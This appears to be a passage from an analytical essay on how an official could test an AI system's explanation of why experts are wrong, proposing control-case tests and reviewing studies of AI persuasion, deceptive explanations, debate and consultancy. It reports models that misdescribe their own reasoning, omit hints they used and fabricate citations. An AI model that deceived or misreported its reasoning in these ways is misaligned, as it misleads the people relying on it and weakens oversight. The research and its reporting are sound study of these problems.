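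The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. These limits also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent.

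Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. An official may therefore be more impressed by forty reasons why dieticians went wrong than by three, even if the case is no better. She could limit the system's explanation to one cause and one page.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But this fading does little to protect an official who has to decide about the agency's chocolate orders within the week.

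Tailoring an explanation to its reader might add to the risk, for example if the system knew she distrusted large companies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. One study found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were clearly more persuasive, while another found only small effects.

### Adding "because"

In those experiments, the persuaders could use any argument they liked. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured what an explanation adds to a bare verdict. They asked 589 people to each rate how true 20 news headlines seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. An AI system then called each headline true or false, sometimes incorrectly, and participants could revise their ratings. For about half the participants, the system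 also gave a reason.

An incorrect verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. People also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and part of the difference may come from people's initial ratings, since someone who already thinks a true headline is true has little room to change their rating when the system agrees.

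The explanations came from GPT-3, a model several generations old, and the researchers picked the better ones. Their preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that people who did well on a test of careful thinking showed no clear resistance to them. People who said they knew a lot about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. But explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not support their verdict, so checking the logic probably helps.

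One of the preprint's examples shows how easy it is to accept a fluent explanation. Flight recorders are orange, but the preprint lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement. It labels an explanation about corrosion-proof paint "commonly known as matte black" as honest, and it labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. The item comes from a separate set of trivia questions, so it does not affect the results for headlines.

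### Persuasion and explanations of error

The official will receive an account of why specialists went wrong, and none of these experiments tested that kind of explanation. Hackenburg's persuaders argued for policies, and Danry's system gave reasons for thinking a headline true or false. Both would fall under the first-order case in the chocolate example.

The conspiracy experiments come closer, because a conspiracy theory usually includes a claim about who hid the truth and why other people believe the official account. But the models could also produce arguments about the event itself, and the experiments did not measure how much of a 12-point change came from explaining other people's error.

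An explanation of why the human consensus went wrong could be more persuasive than other arguments because it challenges the official's main reason for doubting the AI. It could also be less persuasive if readers dislike accusations against respected people. A researcher could test this by giving all readers the same dissent, with a true explanation of the error added for some, a false one for others and none for the rest.

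The participants also differed from the official in some ways. They were online volunteers with no reason to investigate, and most conversations lasted only minutes, whereas she has staff, time and a decision to defend. Still, the experiments do establish that she should not rely on her own sense of whether an explanation is true.

### False explanations without any intent to deceive

In the conspiracy experiments, people instructed the models to argue for a side. A system without such instructions can also give a false explanation, partly because of the order of the official's questions. The system first concludes that this chocolate causes schizophrenia, and she then asks why dieticians disagree. It has to explain an outcome it takes for granted, much like the people who had to explain a patient's suicide.

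Language models also sometimes misdescribe how they reached an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, described carrying the one, as a person who learned addition at school would. Researchers who examined the model's internal computation found that it had instead used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit.

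In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a model used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Newer models may differ, but the problem remains open. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale may make people more willing to accept a recommendation even when the rationale doesn't faithfully identify what the recommendation was based on.

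A system that misdescribes its own reasoning could still be right about the dieticians. The misdescription matters most when the official asks why the system avoided their error. It may credit a set of hospital records when the wording of her question actually pushed it toward finding harm. She could ask again in neutral words, with and without the records, to see whether its conclusion changes.

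Invented sources are another danger. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's citations and 18 percent of GPT-4's were to works that did not exist. More recently, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, and 4 to 6 percent of its claims were still clearly false. At about 12 substantive claims per conversation, that is roughly one false claim in every two conversations, although an automated checker scored the claims and may have made mistakes.

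The official's staff can find out in minutes whether a paper exists, but checking whether it had the effect the system describes takes longer. Palmer's paper on stomach bacteria was real, but it was published too late to have caused the belief that people blame on it.

### A mistaken picture of human judgment

A system may also explain people badly because it misjudges how they think. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict which of two gambles people would choose. They compared the predictions with people's real choices on 9,831 problems and with a standard rule for rational choice. The rule is to multiply each payoff by its probability, add the results, and take the gamble with the higher total. A 50% chance of $10 is worth $5 by this rule, but many people would rather have $5 for certain.

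When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule, while the actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. GPT-4o's predictions correlated moderately with the actual choices, at 0.61. When the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

A system that makes this assumption about dieticians would tend to look for rational reasons why they were wrong, perhaps that they lacked a crucial trial or profited from the error. It would be less likely to consider habit, or giving too much weight to a typical case, as emergency doctors seem to have done with chest pain. This is an inference from experiments on gambling, and nobody has tested it on explanations of scientific error.

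The official may not notice the problem, because people make the same assumption about one another. In a second task, Liu and colleagues compared what models and people inferred about someone's preferences from that person's choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. An explanation that portrays dieticians as more calculating than they are could therefore seem natural to the official.

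Later evidence is mixed, and much of it concerns a different question. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025) reports another study in which AI systems assumed people were more rational and strategic than they are. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models usually try to maximize expected gains when making their own choices, but a model could do that and still predict people well. In contrast, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* article, "Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments". But a model might predict how the average person reacts in an experiment and still be wrong about why a particular profession came to hold a particular belief.

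### Which explanations are hardest to fake

The official can give more weight to an explanation if a false one like it would have been hard to produce. No experiment has ranked error explanations by how hard they are to fake, so the order below, from easiest to hardest, is based on what it would take to make up each kind.

| Kind of explanation | Chocolate example | What a false version would require |
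|---|---|---|
| General accusation | Dieticians are biased | Nothing |
| True facts with an implied connection | Candy makers paid for forty studies | A search for facts that look bad, which most fields can supply |
| Specific story | A typist misplaced a decimal point in a 1962 food table | A source that readers will not look up, or no source at all |
| Cause that fits many records | The questionnaire arrived in 1985, and only dieticians who used it are confident | A story that matches the dates, places and opinions in records the official can open |
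| Mistake that anyone can reproduce | The standard analysis leaves out everyone under 30 | A real mistake, with only its influence on the experts made up |
| Successful prediction of unknown errors | The questionnaire misjudged these ten foods and got those ten right | Luck, or knowledge of the answers |

Anyone with the training could confirm the gap in the usual gluon proof, so an AI system could not have faked it. But the system could have exaggerated how many physicists the gap had misled.

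A detailed prediction is unlikely to be right by luck. If a questionnaire misjudged ten of twenty foods, a system asked to name those ten could pick 184,756 different sets, only one of which is completely right. A correct answer is more likely if the system knows something relevant about the foods, and the test is worthless if it has read a study that gives the answers.

An explanation that fits many records can still be false, because a capable system can read thousands of documents and try one cause after another until one matches them all. To reduce that risk, the official could withhold some evidence, such as her survey of where dieticians trained and who funded them, until the system has predicted in writing which dieticians are most confident that chocolate is safe.

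## Testing the explainer on a consensus known to be right

The official can measure how easily her system produces a convincing false explanation. She asks it to explain mistakes that experts really made and mistakes they never made, then has people rate the answers without knowing which are which. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, though most of the materials for it exist.

### The comparison

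The test needs two lists. One contains consensuses that researchers later overturned, such as the belief that human cells have 48 chromosomes. The other contains correct consensuses as controls, such as the belief that fruit fly cells have eight. The system gets the same instructions for every item: specialists believe this, assume they are wrong, and explain why they went wrong.

For the fruit fly, the system might write that chromosomes overlapped under early microscopes, and that geneticists stopped checking the count once they had found four groups of linked genes, matching the four pairs of chromosomes. That sounds reasonable, although there was no mistake to explain. If raters find it as good as the system's explanation of the mistaken human count of 48, a good explanation from this system is worth little.

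In the chocolate case, the system reached its conclusion on its own, whereas in this test it explains errors on request. The comparison therefore measures only what the explanation adds. The official has to judge separately how much weight to give the system's dissent.

### Making the two lists comparable

Each overturned consensus needs a control from the same field and period, with a similar amount of research and commercial money behind it. A system can tell a richer story about a drug than about a fruit fly, so if all the overturned cases were drugs and all the controls were chromosome counts, the scores would differ because of the topics.

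Preventing the system from recognizing famous cases is harder. A model trained on the history of the chromosome count can repeat historians' explanations of the error, but no such history exists for the chocolate control, where the consensus was right. The model may also recognize that a control is true and give a weaker explanation of the supposed error. Both effects would make its explanations look more informative than they are.

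One remedy is to tell the model to disregard later knowledge. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a prompt telling a model that its memory ends on December 31 of a given year and that it must assume it never learned anything after that. But the later knowledge is still in the model and may affect the answer. Obscure cases are safer because the model is less likely to have learned how they turned out. The official should also ask the system, in a separate conversation, whether each consensus survived, and separate the cases it could answer from the rest when reporting results.

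She cannot guess which ones it had learned. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) reports that models kept outdated content in 10.7 percent of cases where new guidance changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0 percent of cases where the guidance only added something.

Some systems will refuse to explain an error they don't believe exists, much as GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theories it was supposed to promote. The official should decide beforehand how to count refusals. The simplest rule is to count each one as a failure, but she should also report the number of refusals on each list. A system that refuses only because it remembers the verdict will have no reason to refuse in the chocolate case, where it has no verdict to remember.

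### Rating the explanations

The six parts of a complete answer can serve as the rating form, with one point for each part and a pass mark of five. The official should fix the form and the pass mark before the system writes anything, so that she can't choose a pass mark that gives the result she wants. Raters should record whether they recognized the case and guess which list it came from. If they guess well on cases where their scores do not differ, something other than the quality of the explanation is revealing the list.

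*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) shows how to document such a test. Its public files include the preregistered plans, raw prompts and responses, two judges' verdicts on each response, and records of a human audit.

The system should give a source for every factual claim. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends taking references from bibliographic databases instead of letting a model write them freely, and then checking that each source supports the precise claim. Citations can unblind raters, however, because a rater who sees a citation to the trial that overturned a practice knows that the consensus was wrong. The system should therefore cite only documents from before the verdict, for both controls and overturned cases. A staff member who isn't a rater can check the sources and give the raters the results without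 the titles.

Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. The official could put each case to the system ten times, in new conversations, and count how often it gives the same main cause. If it gives a bad questionnaire in one conversation, industry money in another and careless citation in a third, it is probably choosing from a stock of plausible causes. But a system can repeat one false explanation ten times, so she should compare its consistency on the two lists before treating consistency as a good sign.

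She should decide in advance which of the ten runs the raters will see. If she plans to pick the best of ten explanations for chocolate, she has to do the same for every test case, because picking the best also raises the scores of false explanations.

Finally, a second system can explain the opposite error. The first explains why biologists wrongly counted 48 chromosomes, and the second explains why someone might wrongly count 46, perhaps because squashing the cells pushed two chromosomes out of view. Raters score both explanations. A rich and messy literature gives both systems ample material, so the gap between their scores may be more informative than either score alone. The systems should trade roles on half the cases, in case one writes better than the other.

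### An example with forty cases

The results in this example are invented. The official chooses 20 overturned consensuses and 20 controls, and her system explains the supposed error in each. Raters score the explanations as written, then score them again after her staff have checked the records. In the second round, an explanation fails if the records do not show the cause it names.

| | Overturned cases that pass | Controls that pass | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
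|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |
| After checking records | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 60% | 15% | 4.0 |

The likelihood ratio is the hit rate (the share of overturned cases whose explanations pass) divided by the false-alarm rate (the share of controls whose explanations pass). Before the check, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4, so a passing explanation is only 1.4 times as probable when the experts are wrong as when they are right. After the check, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4.

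A failing explanation is also evidence. Its ratio is the share of overturned cases whose explanations fail divided by the share of controls whose explanations fail. This ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6 for the explanations as written and 0.40 / 0.85, or about 0.47, after the check. In this example, a failure after the check would roughly halve the odds that the dissent is right.

Forty cases leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first ratio runs from about 0.8 to 2.4, so the explanations as written might carry no information. The interval for the second runs from about 1.3 to 12. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between 70 and 50 percent, the official would need about 93 cases on each list. Running each case ten times would not help, because precision depends on the number of separate consensuses.

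A perfect result needs similar caution. If none of the 20 controls passed, the ratio would be infinite, but a system with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 14 percent would produce that result about one time in twenty.

### Reversed medical practices

Medicine has the largest ready supply of cases, because researchers have cataloged established treatments that later failed in trials. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 found it no better than a lesser treatment, a result the researchers call a reversal. Another 138 reaffirmed the practice, and 79 were inconclusive.

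The reaffirmed practices could serve as controls. They come from the same journal and decade as the reversals, and in both groups somebody thought an accepted practice was worth testing. With 146 reversals and 138 reaffirmed practices, the catalog is also big enough for the larger test, if most of the entries are usable.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and to later years of the first journal. It found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomized trials, after excluding 19 candidates that a systematic review contradicted. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 and were inconclusive on another 109, and the remaining 78 had no review. The published counts combine positive and inconclusive trials of established practices, so an evaluator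 who wanted controls from this catalog would have to separate them.

*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a smaller catalog of cancer reversals, lists 64 from 2009 to 2018. Systematic reviews confirmed only 20 of them, and 41 had no meta-analysis.

Reversing a medical practice does not always mean overturning a consensus. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if they could prove that doctors used it outside trials, even intermittently. Their list of reversals includes vitamin A for newborns in Africa, though the World Health Organization had said there was too little evidence for a recommendation.

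Thigh-length compression stockings after a stroke make a better test case, because national guidelines recommended them to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial published in 2009, clots formed in 10 percent of patients with the stockings and 10.5 percent of those without, and the stockings caused more harm than going without them. The official should keep only practices that most specialists supported, according to guidelines or surveys.

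The catalogs also do not show how often medical consensus is wrong. Science-Based Medicine, a website about evidence in medicine, points out that researchers would not have tested these practices unless somebody already doubted them. An explanation may also be easier to write where doubters have already published their reasons.

Many reversals also have similar explanations. Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that doctors often adopt practices based on nonrandomized data or biological plausibility. A system could write "nobody had run a proper trial" for every case and be right about most of the reversals. But the explanation would also be true of many practices that later trials reaffirmed, so its ratio would be close to one.

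Cochrane reviews are another source of controls. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 16,501 of them and found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The verdict changed on 512, which leaves 1,023 possible controls. Only 275 of the 512 started from a definite yes or no. The rest started from "not enough information", so they had no earlier conclusion to overturn. The researchers checked the changed verdicts by hand but relied on a language model to label most of the others. In a sample of 100 reviews, 92 percent of the model's labels were correct, so the official should check any control she uses.

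Their results also show why recognition is a problem for medical cases. They found every one of these reviews in the training data of one open model, OLMo 2, where the older reviews appeared more often. Eight models, the newest from January 2025, gave the outdated verdict in 32 to 41 percent of their answers to the 512 questions. An evaluator using this material would be testing a model's uneven memory as well as its ability to explain.

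### Models that could not have read the verdict

Several groups have recently trained language models only on text from before a given date. If no newer text leaked into the training data, such a model has no information about which beliefs were later rejected.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It was trained on English text from before 1931, when biologists still believed that humans had 48 chromosomes. An evaluator could ask talkie to explain what is wrong with that count and with the correct count for fruit flies, and it could not copy later historians' explanations because its training text predates them.

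Levine and colleagues report that talkie knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so the data are not perfectly clean. They also used current Claude models to train it for conversation, which they acknowledge makes its behavior somewhat modern. After that training, an earlier, smaller version was "speaking in listicles".

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, restricted the training text for their smaller model, TypewriterLM, more tightly. Even its conversational training used answers built from words in historical documents. Some later text still got in, partly because library records listed the year a journal began instead of the year each volume was published. The researchers traced an answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this dating error.

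Luo and colleagues also tested several such models on historical events. Under their strict standard, which required the right year and some correct information, talkie recalled 34.5 percent of events from before its cutoff and the best version of TypewriterLM recalled 6.2 percent. None of the models recalled more than 0.1 percent of events from after its cutoff. This last result is encouraging, but a model that recalls little about its own period would not reveal much about a later one either.

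Asking a model what it knows is therefore a weak check. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a model of classical Chinese, instead measures the probability the model assigns to passages about each year in historical chronicles. The model should assign lower probabilities to passages about events after its 1840 cutoff. Models of older text showed a similar drop even when their training data did not end in 1840, so the drop alone does not prove that a model's training data stopped at its cutoff. For the chromosome case, an evaluator could compare the probabilities talkie assigns to "46" and "48" in the same sentence.

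The bigger difficulty is that the official wants to know about her own system. A weak model might fail to explain either kind of case, and she could learn nothing about a stronger one from that failure. Levine and colleagues do offer a way to study hindsight separately from ability, because they built a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computation but trained on text from the web. If both models received the same conversational training, an evaluator could run the comparison on each. If the twin separated the two lists much better than talkie did, hindsight would be a likely reason, although the twin also scores somewhat higher in general.

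For medical cases, later cutoffs are more useful. Luo and colleagues cite families of models with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. A model with a 2008 cutoff could not have read the 2009 trial of stockings. But the largest of these models has only 4 billion parameters, so it too may write poor explanations of everything.

The official could avoid hindsight in her own system by using trials that have not finished. She would list trials now testing established practices, have the system explain why each practice is a mistake, and have the explanations rated before any results arrive. She would then use the results to sort the cases into overturned and control. About 40 percent of the tests of established practices in the first catalog were reversals, and about 24 percent in the second, so she would need roughly 50 to 85 trials to get 20 reversals. This could take years, which is too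 long for a decision about chocolate but reasonable for an agency that expects to use such systems regularly.

### The nearest studies

One test in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) covers part of the comparison. It checks whether a model tells users they are wrong when they are right, for example by replying that photosynthesis is not a well-known scientific term. This measures false dissent but doesn't require the model to explain why everyone else disagrees.

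*Phantom Evidence* (2026) comes closer in method. It proposes running the entire AI-assisted analysis, including the step where someone selects the best result, on a negative control, a case where there is nothing to find. Dividing 1 by the share of these runs that still produce a finding indicates how much a finding is worth.

The official can start with control consensuses alone, which are much easier to find than overturned ones and don't require her to know why anyone went wrong. Since a hit rate cannot exceed 100 percent, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed one divided by the false-alarm rate, and she can estimate that ceiling from the controls. If half of them pass, as they did on first reading in the invented example, the estimated ceiling is two, however well the system explains real mistakes.

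## Who should examine the explanation

Someone has to check the system's claims and decide whether its explanation is sound. The examiners could be the dieticians whose consensus it disputes, experts from other fields, people with no special training (including the official herself), or other AI systems. Each group would catch some mistakes and miss others, so the official will probably need more than one.

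### The accused experts

Dieticians know the research best. If the system claims that every large study grouped all kinds of chocolate together, a dietician may immediately remember one that did not, which an outsider might take weeks to find. Dieticians also know things that were never published, such as why a research team chose one questionnaire over another.

The dieticians also have a stake in the answer. If the explanation is right, they have given bad advice for years, and the bias blind spot may keep them from noticing how much that affects their judgment. A court lets an accused man testify but does not let him judge his own case. The official can likewise hear the dieticians' evidence and have someone else judge the explanation.

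This is harder if the system says that the dieticians are biased. Once the official believes that, she will discount whatever they reply, so the accusation discredits the people most able to refute it before they have said anything. It has this effect even if the system never treats their denial as proof of a cover-up.

One remedy is to make the dieticians answer the factual claims before the official hears any claim about motive:

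1. The official tells the system to put its claims about motive in a separate document, which her staff hold back. "The 1985 questionnaire has one entry for chocolate" is a factual claim, and so is "candy makers paid for forty studies". "Dieticians defended the questionnaire to keep the money coming" is a claim about motive.
2. Her staff collect the records that bear on the factual claims. They then send the claims to several dieticians, who reply separately, in writing, with documents attached.
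3. Someone with no stake in the answer checks the documents.
4. The official reads the claims about motive only if the factual claims survive, and asks what the motive adds to them.

A document is equally good evidence when a biased person finds it. If a dietician points to a page in a 1991 study that lists candy bars separately, the official can read the page herself, and the dietician's grants don't change what is printed there. Motive matters when the dieticians offer only their own judgment, for instance that the questionnaire was good enough. The official then needs someone else's judgment as well.

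The rule has drawbacks. It gives the dieticians time to discard awkward records or agree on a story, so her staff should collect the records first and ask for separate replies. American geneticists presented a united front on radiation in 1956, and dieticians might do the same. The rule also delays a true accusation, though not by much. In Miller's imaginary tobacco case, the claims that companies paid for every study and hid the unfavorable results are factual, so they would go out in the first round.

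### Experts from other fields

People who have never publicly defended the dieticians' view can check parts of the explanation. A statistician who has never worked on diet can judge whether a questionnaire with one entry for chocolate would miss a harm confined to candy bars. A historian can work out when the questionnaire was written and when the consensus formed, and an accountant can trace the grants.

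Being outside the field does not guarantee independence. A heart researcher who relies on the same questionnaire would have almost as much to lose as the dieticians. The official should therefore choose outsiders according to the cause alleged in the system's explanation. If that cause is a questionnaire, she needs people who don't use it, and if it is candy makers' money, she needs people who have never taken any. She could draw up a list of names and let the dieticians and the system's supplier each strike some off, so that neither picks the examiner.

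Outsiders can also mistake normal practice for misconduct. A statistician might find it suspicious that researchers kept using an old questionnaire, when they kept it to compare new results with old ones. Asking the dieticians to correct only factual errors in the outsider's draft would catch some of these mistakes.

### Lay readers with the evidence in front of them

The official will do part of the examination herself, by comparing what the system says with the documents it cites. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested how well people without special training do this. They gave 208 online participants eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model had labeled each claim true or false and stated its certainty as a percentage, and half of its verdicts were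 wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They then either used the verdict or said it needed more research.

Participants followed the AI's verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent when it was wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage. The type of text had no detectable effect on how often people followed the verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

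The evidence mattered more to participants, who said they had used it in 68 percent of their decisions. Only three people opened no documents. But explanations reduced how much people read. Of the participants without a real explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the other two groups. The official should therefore open the documents before she reads the system's account of them.

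In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, false explanations did make wrong verdicts more convincing. The difference may be due to easier access to evidence in Warren's study, where participants could compare each explanation with its sources in one click. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10 to 28 percent of participants followed links to outside pages. If the official circulates the explanation in her agency, she should therefore attach the documents instead of linking to them.

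Her task is harder than the participants' in several ways. She has a whole literature to examine, while they had two short documents per claim. The researchers removed the names of the sources, and some participants then judged credibility by whether a text contained statistics. A system could exploit this habit by filling its explanation with numbers. The explanations in the study covered the reasons for a verdict or for the model's uncertainty, but not why anyone else had gone wrong.

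Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that reprints this experiment, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: plausibility (people find it coherent and understandable), faithfulness (it reflects how the model reached its output) and usefulness for what the reader is trying to do. An error explanation also has to be true of the dieticians, and none of these qualities guarantees that.

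### Explanations that anticipate a mistake

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to an error explanation. A contrastive explanation gives reasons for choosing one answer over another that the reader is likely to prefer. Participants chose exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI told them that many people would choose resistance training, but that Pilates was better because it does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the popular choice with a separate model trained on what other people had chosen without help.

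The analysis included 628 participants. Those who had read contrastive explanations later got 47 percent of new problems right without help, adjusted for their initial performance. The figure was 39 percent for those who had read ordinary explanations, which listed only the merits of the AI's choice, and 32 percent for those who had worked without AI.

But contrastive explanations did not help people notice when the AI was wrong. Participants followed its wrong advice 58 percent of the time with either kind of explanation. Across all the groups with AI, people given wrong advice chose the best exercise only 14 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people who had no advice on the same problems.

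The experiment also left out the case that should worry the official most, in which the AI argues against a popular answer that is right. In the version that predicted people's choices, whenever the AI recommended the wrong exercise, the popular choice it argued against was wrong too. If the dieticians are right about chocolate, the system is giving the official an argument against a correct answer.

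### Debate and consultancy

A second AI system could help a lay judge by arguing against the first. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. An official who reads the dissenting system's explanation and asks follow-up questions is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy, except that the dissenting system chose its own side.

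Early results on debate depended on whether the debaters had information the judge lacked. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the source text, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

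Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct judges who start with a false belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Human judges first indicated their own beliefs by choosing between two general statements about, for example, whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. If too many people in a condition held one view, the researchers removed some of them at random to roughly balance true and false starting beliefs.

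Each participant then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. Participants next either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or took part in a consultancy with one copy, then answered again. The debater defending the false statement about aircraft argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

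The AI judges were weaker models. The researchers gave some of them no instructions about what to believe and gave others a true or false general belief, usually in the system prompt. The table shows selected results, and its last column shows whether the change was statistically significant.

| Judge | Procedure | Right before | Right after | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
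| People (80) | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |
| GPT-4o, assigned a belief | Debate | 53.8% | 60.9% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned a belief | Debate | 50.3% | 60.1% | Yes |

Of the people who read a debate, 21 percent switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 percent switched the other way. In consultancy, 20 percent switched to the right answer and 23 percent switched to the wrong one. Yet consultancy raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 for debate. An official who questions the system on her own may therefore become much more confident without being better informed.

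The human result is promising but uncertain. People who began with a false general belief improved from 20 to 44 percent, and those who began with a true one from 62 to 70 percent, but neither gain was statistically significant on its own. The debate group also happened to start with a lower score than the consultancy group. With so few people, chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one between their final scores, 57.6 and 48.8 percent. Another group read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. They got 58 percent right, which was not reliably better than guessing.

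The paper's title overstates how badly the AI judges did, since three of them improved significantly. Most of those without an assigned belief also finished well ahead of the people, largely because they already knew the answers. They would have no such advantage on chocolate, where the answer they are most likely to have learned is the dieticians' own. The results for assigned beliefs are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons.

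In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used a subject on which people hold stronger views. They screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The participants judged specific claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Copies of GPT-4o with access to sources acted as debaters or as the consultant, and participants could question them. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

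Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points among skeptics, though the second figure could be due to chance. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and skeptics slightly more accurate.

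Some of the consultancy sessions closely resemble the official's situation. When the consultant disagreed with the judge's initial answer, it persuaded the judge in 75 percent of sessions if it was right and 51 percent if it was wrong. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, the second figure rose to 60.5 percent. If the official's experience is similar, the system's success in persuading her favors its being right by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

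Giving GPT-4o a set of beliefs had opposite effects in the two experiments. Here, copies that played people with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs got 78.5 percent right after debate, compared with 70.1 percent for the participants themselves and 69.8 percent for GPT-4o without those roles. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o judges got 61 percent right after debate when they were assigned a belief and 85 percent when they weren't. Because results differ this much between models and instructions, an evaluator who wants an AI judge should test the one she plans to use.

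### What debate could add to an error explanation

The judges in both experiments decided factual questions about subjects such as aircraft and viruses. They did not have to evaluate explanations of why a profession had come to believe something false.

Debate might still help with an explanation that misleads by omission, such as a list of candy makers' grants that leaves out the independent studies. An opponent trying to win has a reason to bring up those studies. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the arguments, and both detected appeals to conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of the debates, compared with roughly half of the consultancies.

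The official should have the systems debate whether the questionnaires are why dieticians think this chocolate is safe. The opponent can then defend the knowledge hypothesis, that dieticians think so because good evidence shows it. If the systems instead debate whether the chocolate causes schizophrenia, she will hear the first-order case again. She should also allow herself the verdict "partly", since an alleged cause may account for only some of an error, as Palmer's stain accounted for only some of the bacteria he missed.

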